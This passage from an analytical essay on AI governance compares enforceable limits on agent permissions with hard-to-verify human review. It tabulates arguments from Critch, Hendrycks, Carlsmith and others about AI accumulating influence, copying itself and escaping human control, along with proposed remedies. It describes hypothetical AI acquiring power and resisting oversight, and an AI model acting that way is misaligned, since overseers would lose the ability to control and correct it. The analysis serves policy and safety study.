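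Common limits can act on any of the three costs, but some are easier to enforce than others. An inspector can look at an agent's permissions to check whether it is allowed to spend money or copy itself. It is much harder to find out whether an engineer read a report carefully before approving it. An agreement to limit what agents are allowed to do may therefore hold where an agreement to review their work carefully would fail, even if the two would be equally valuable.

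Kulveit and colleagues list four kinds of remedy: measuring the loss of human influence, preventing AI from accumulating too much of it, strengthening human control, and aligning whole societies and economies with human interests. Limiting AI influence and strengthening human control impose costs on whoever adopts them, so they need agreement among competitors. A government can start measuring the loss of human influence on its own at little expense.

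| Argument | Cost it needs | Evidence for the size of that cost | Remedy that would act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch's production web | Human-oversight cost at wide scope | Few direct measurements at wide scope | Agreements to keep check-ins; faster ways to check |
| Hendrycks on ceding control | Human-oversight cost and autonomy premium | Large gains in some uses, losses in others | Common limits on scope; liability for harm |
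| Hendrycks on selfish AI | Positive alignment tax | A few points in small models, sometimes negative | Alignment research; no authority for AI to copy itself |
| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Very high alignment tax, and a large autonomy premium between states | None for work that people can't judge | New alignment methods; a joint slowdown to gain time |
| Failure of strategy-stealing | Any lasting gap between people's AI and its rivals | Depends mostly on review and scope | Alignment research; early action while people hold most resources |
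| Carlsmith | Autonomy premium (premise 2) and alignment tax (premise 3) | Better for the premium than for the tax | Alignment research; less use of planning agents |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Human-oversight cost and autonomy premium | No estimate in the paper | Equal taxes on human and AI work; shared income; legal limits on AI influence |
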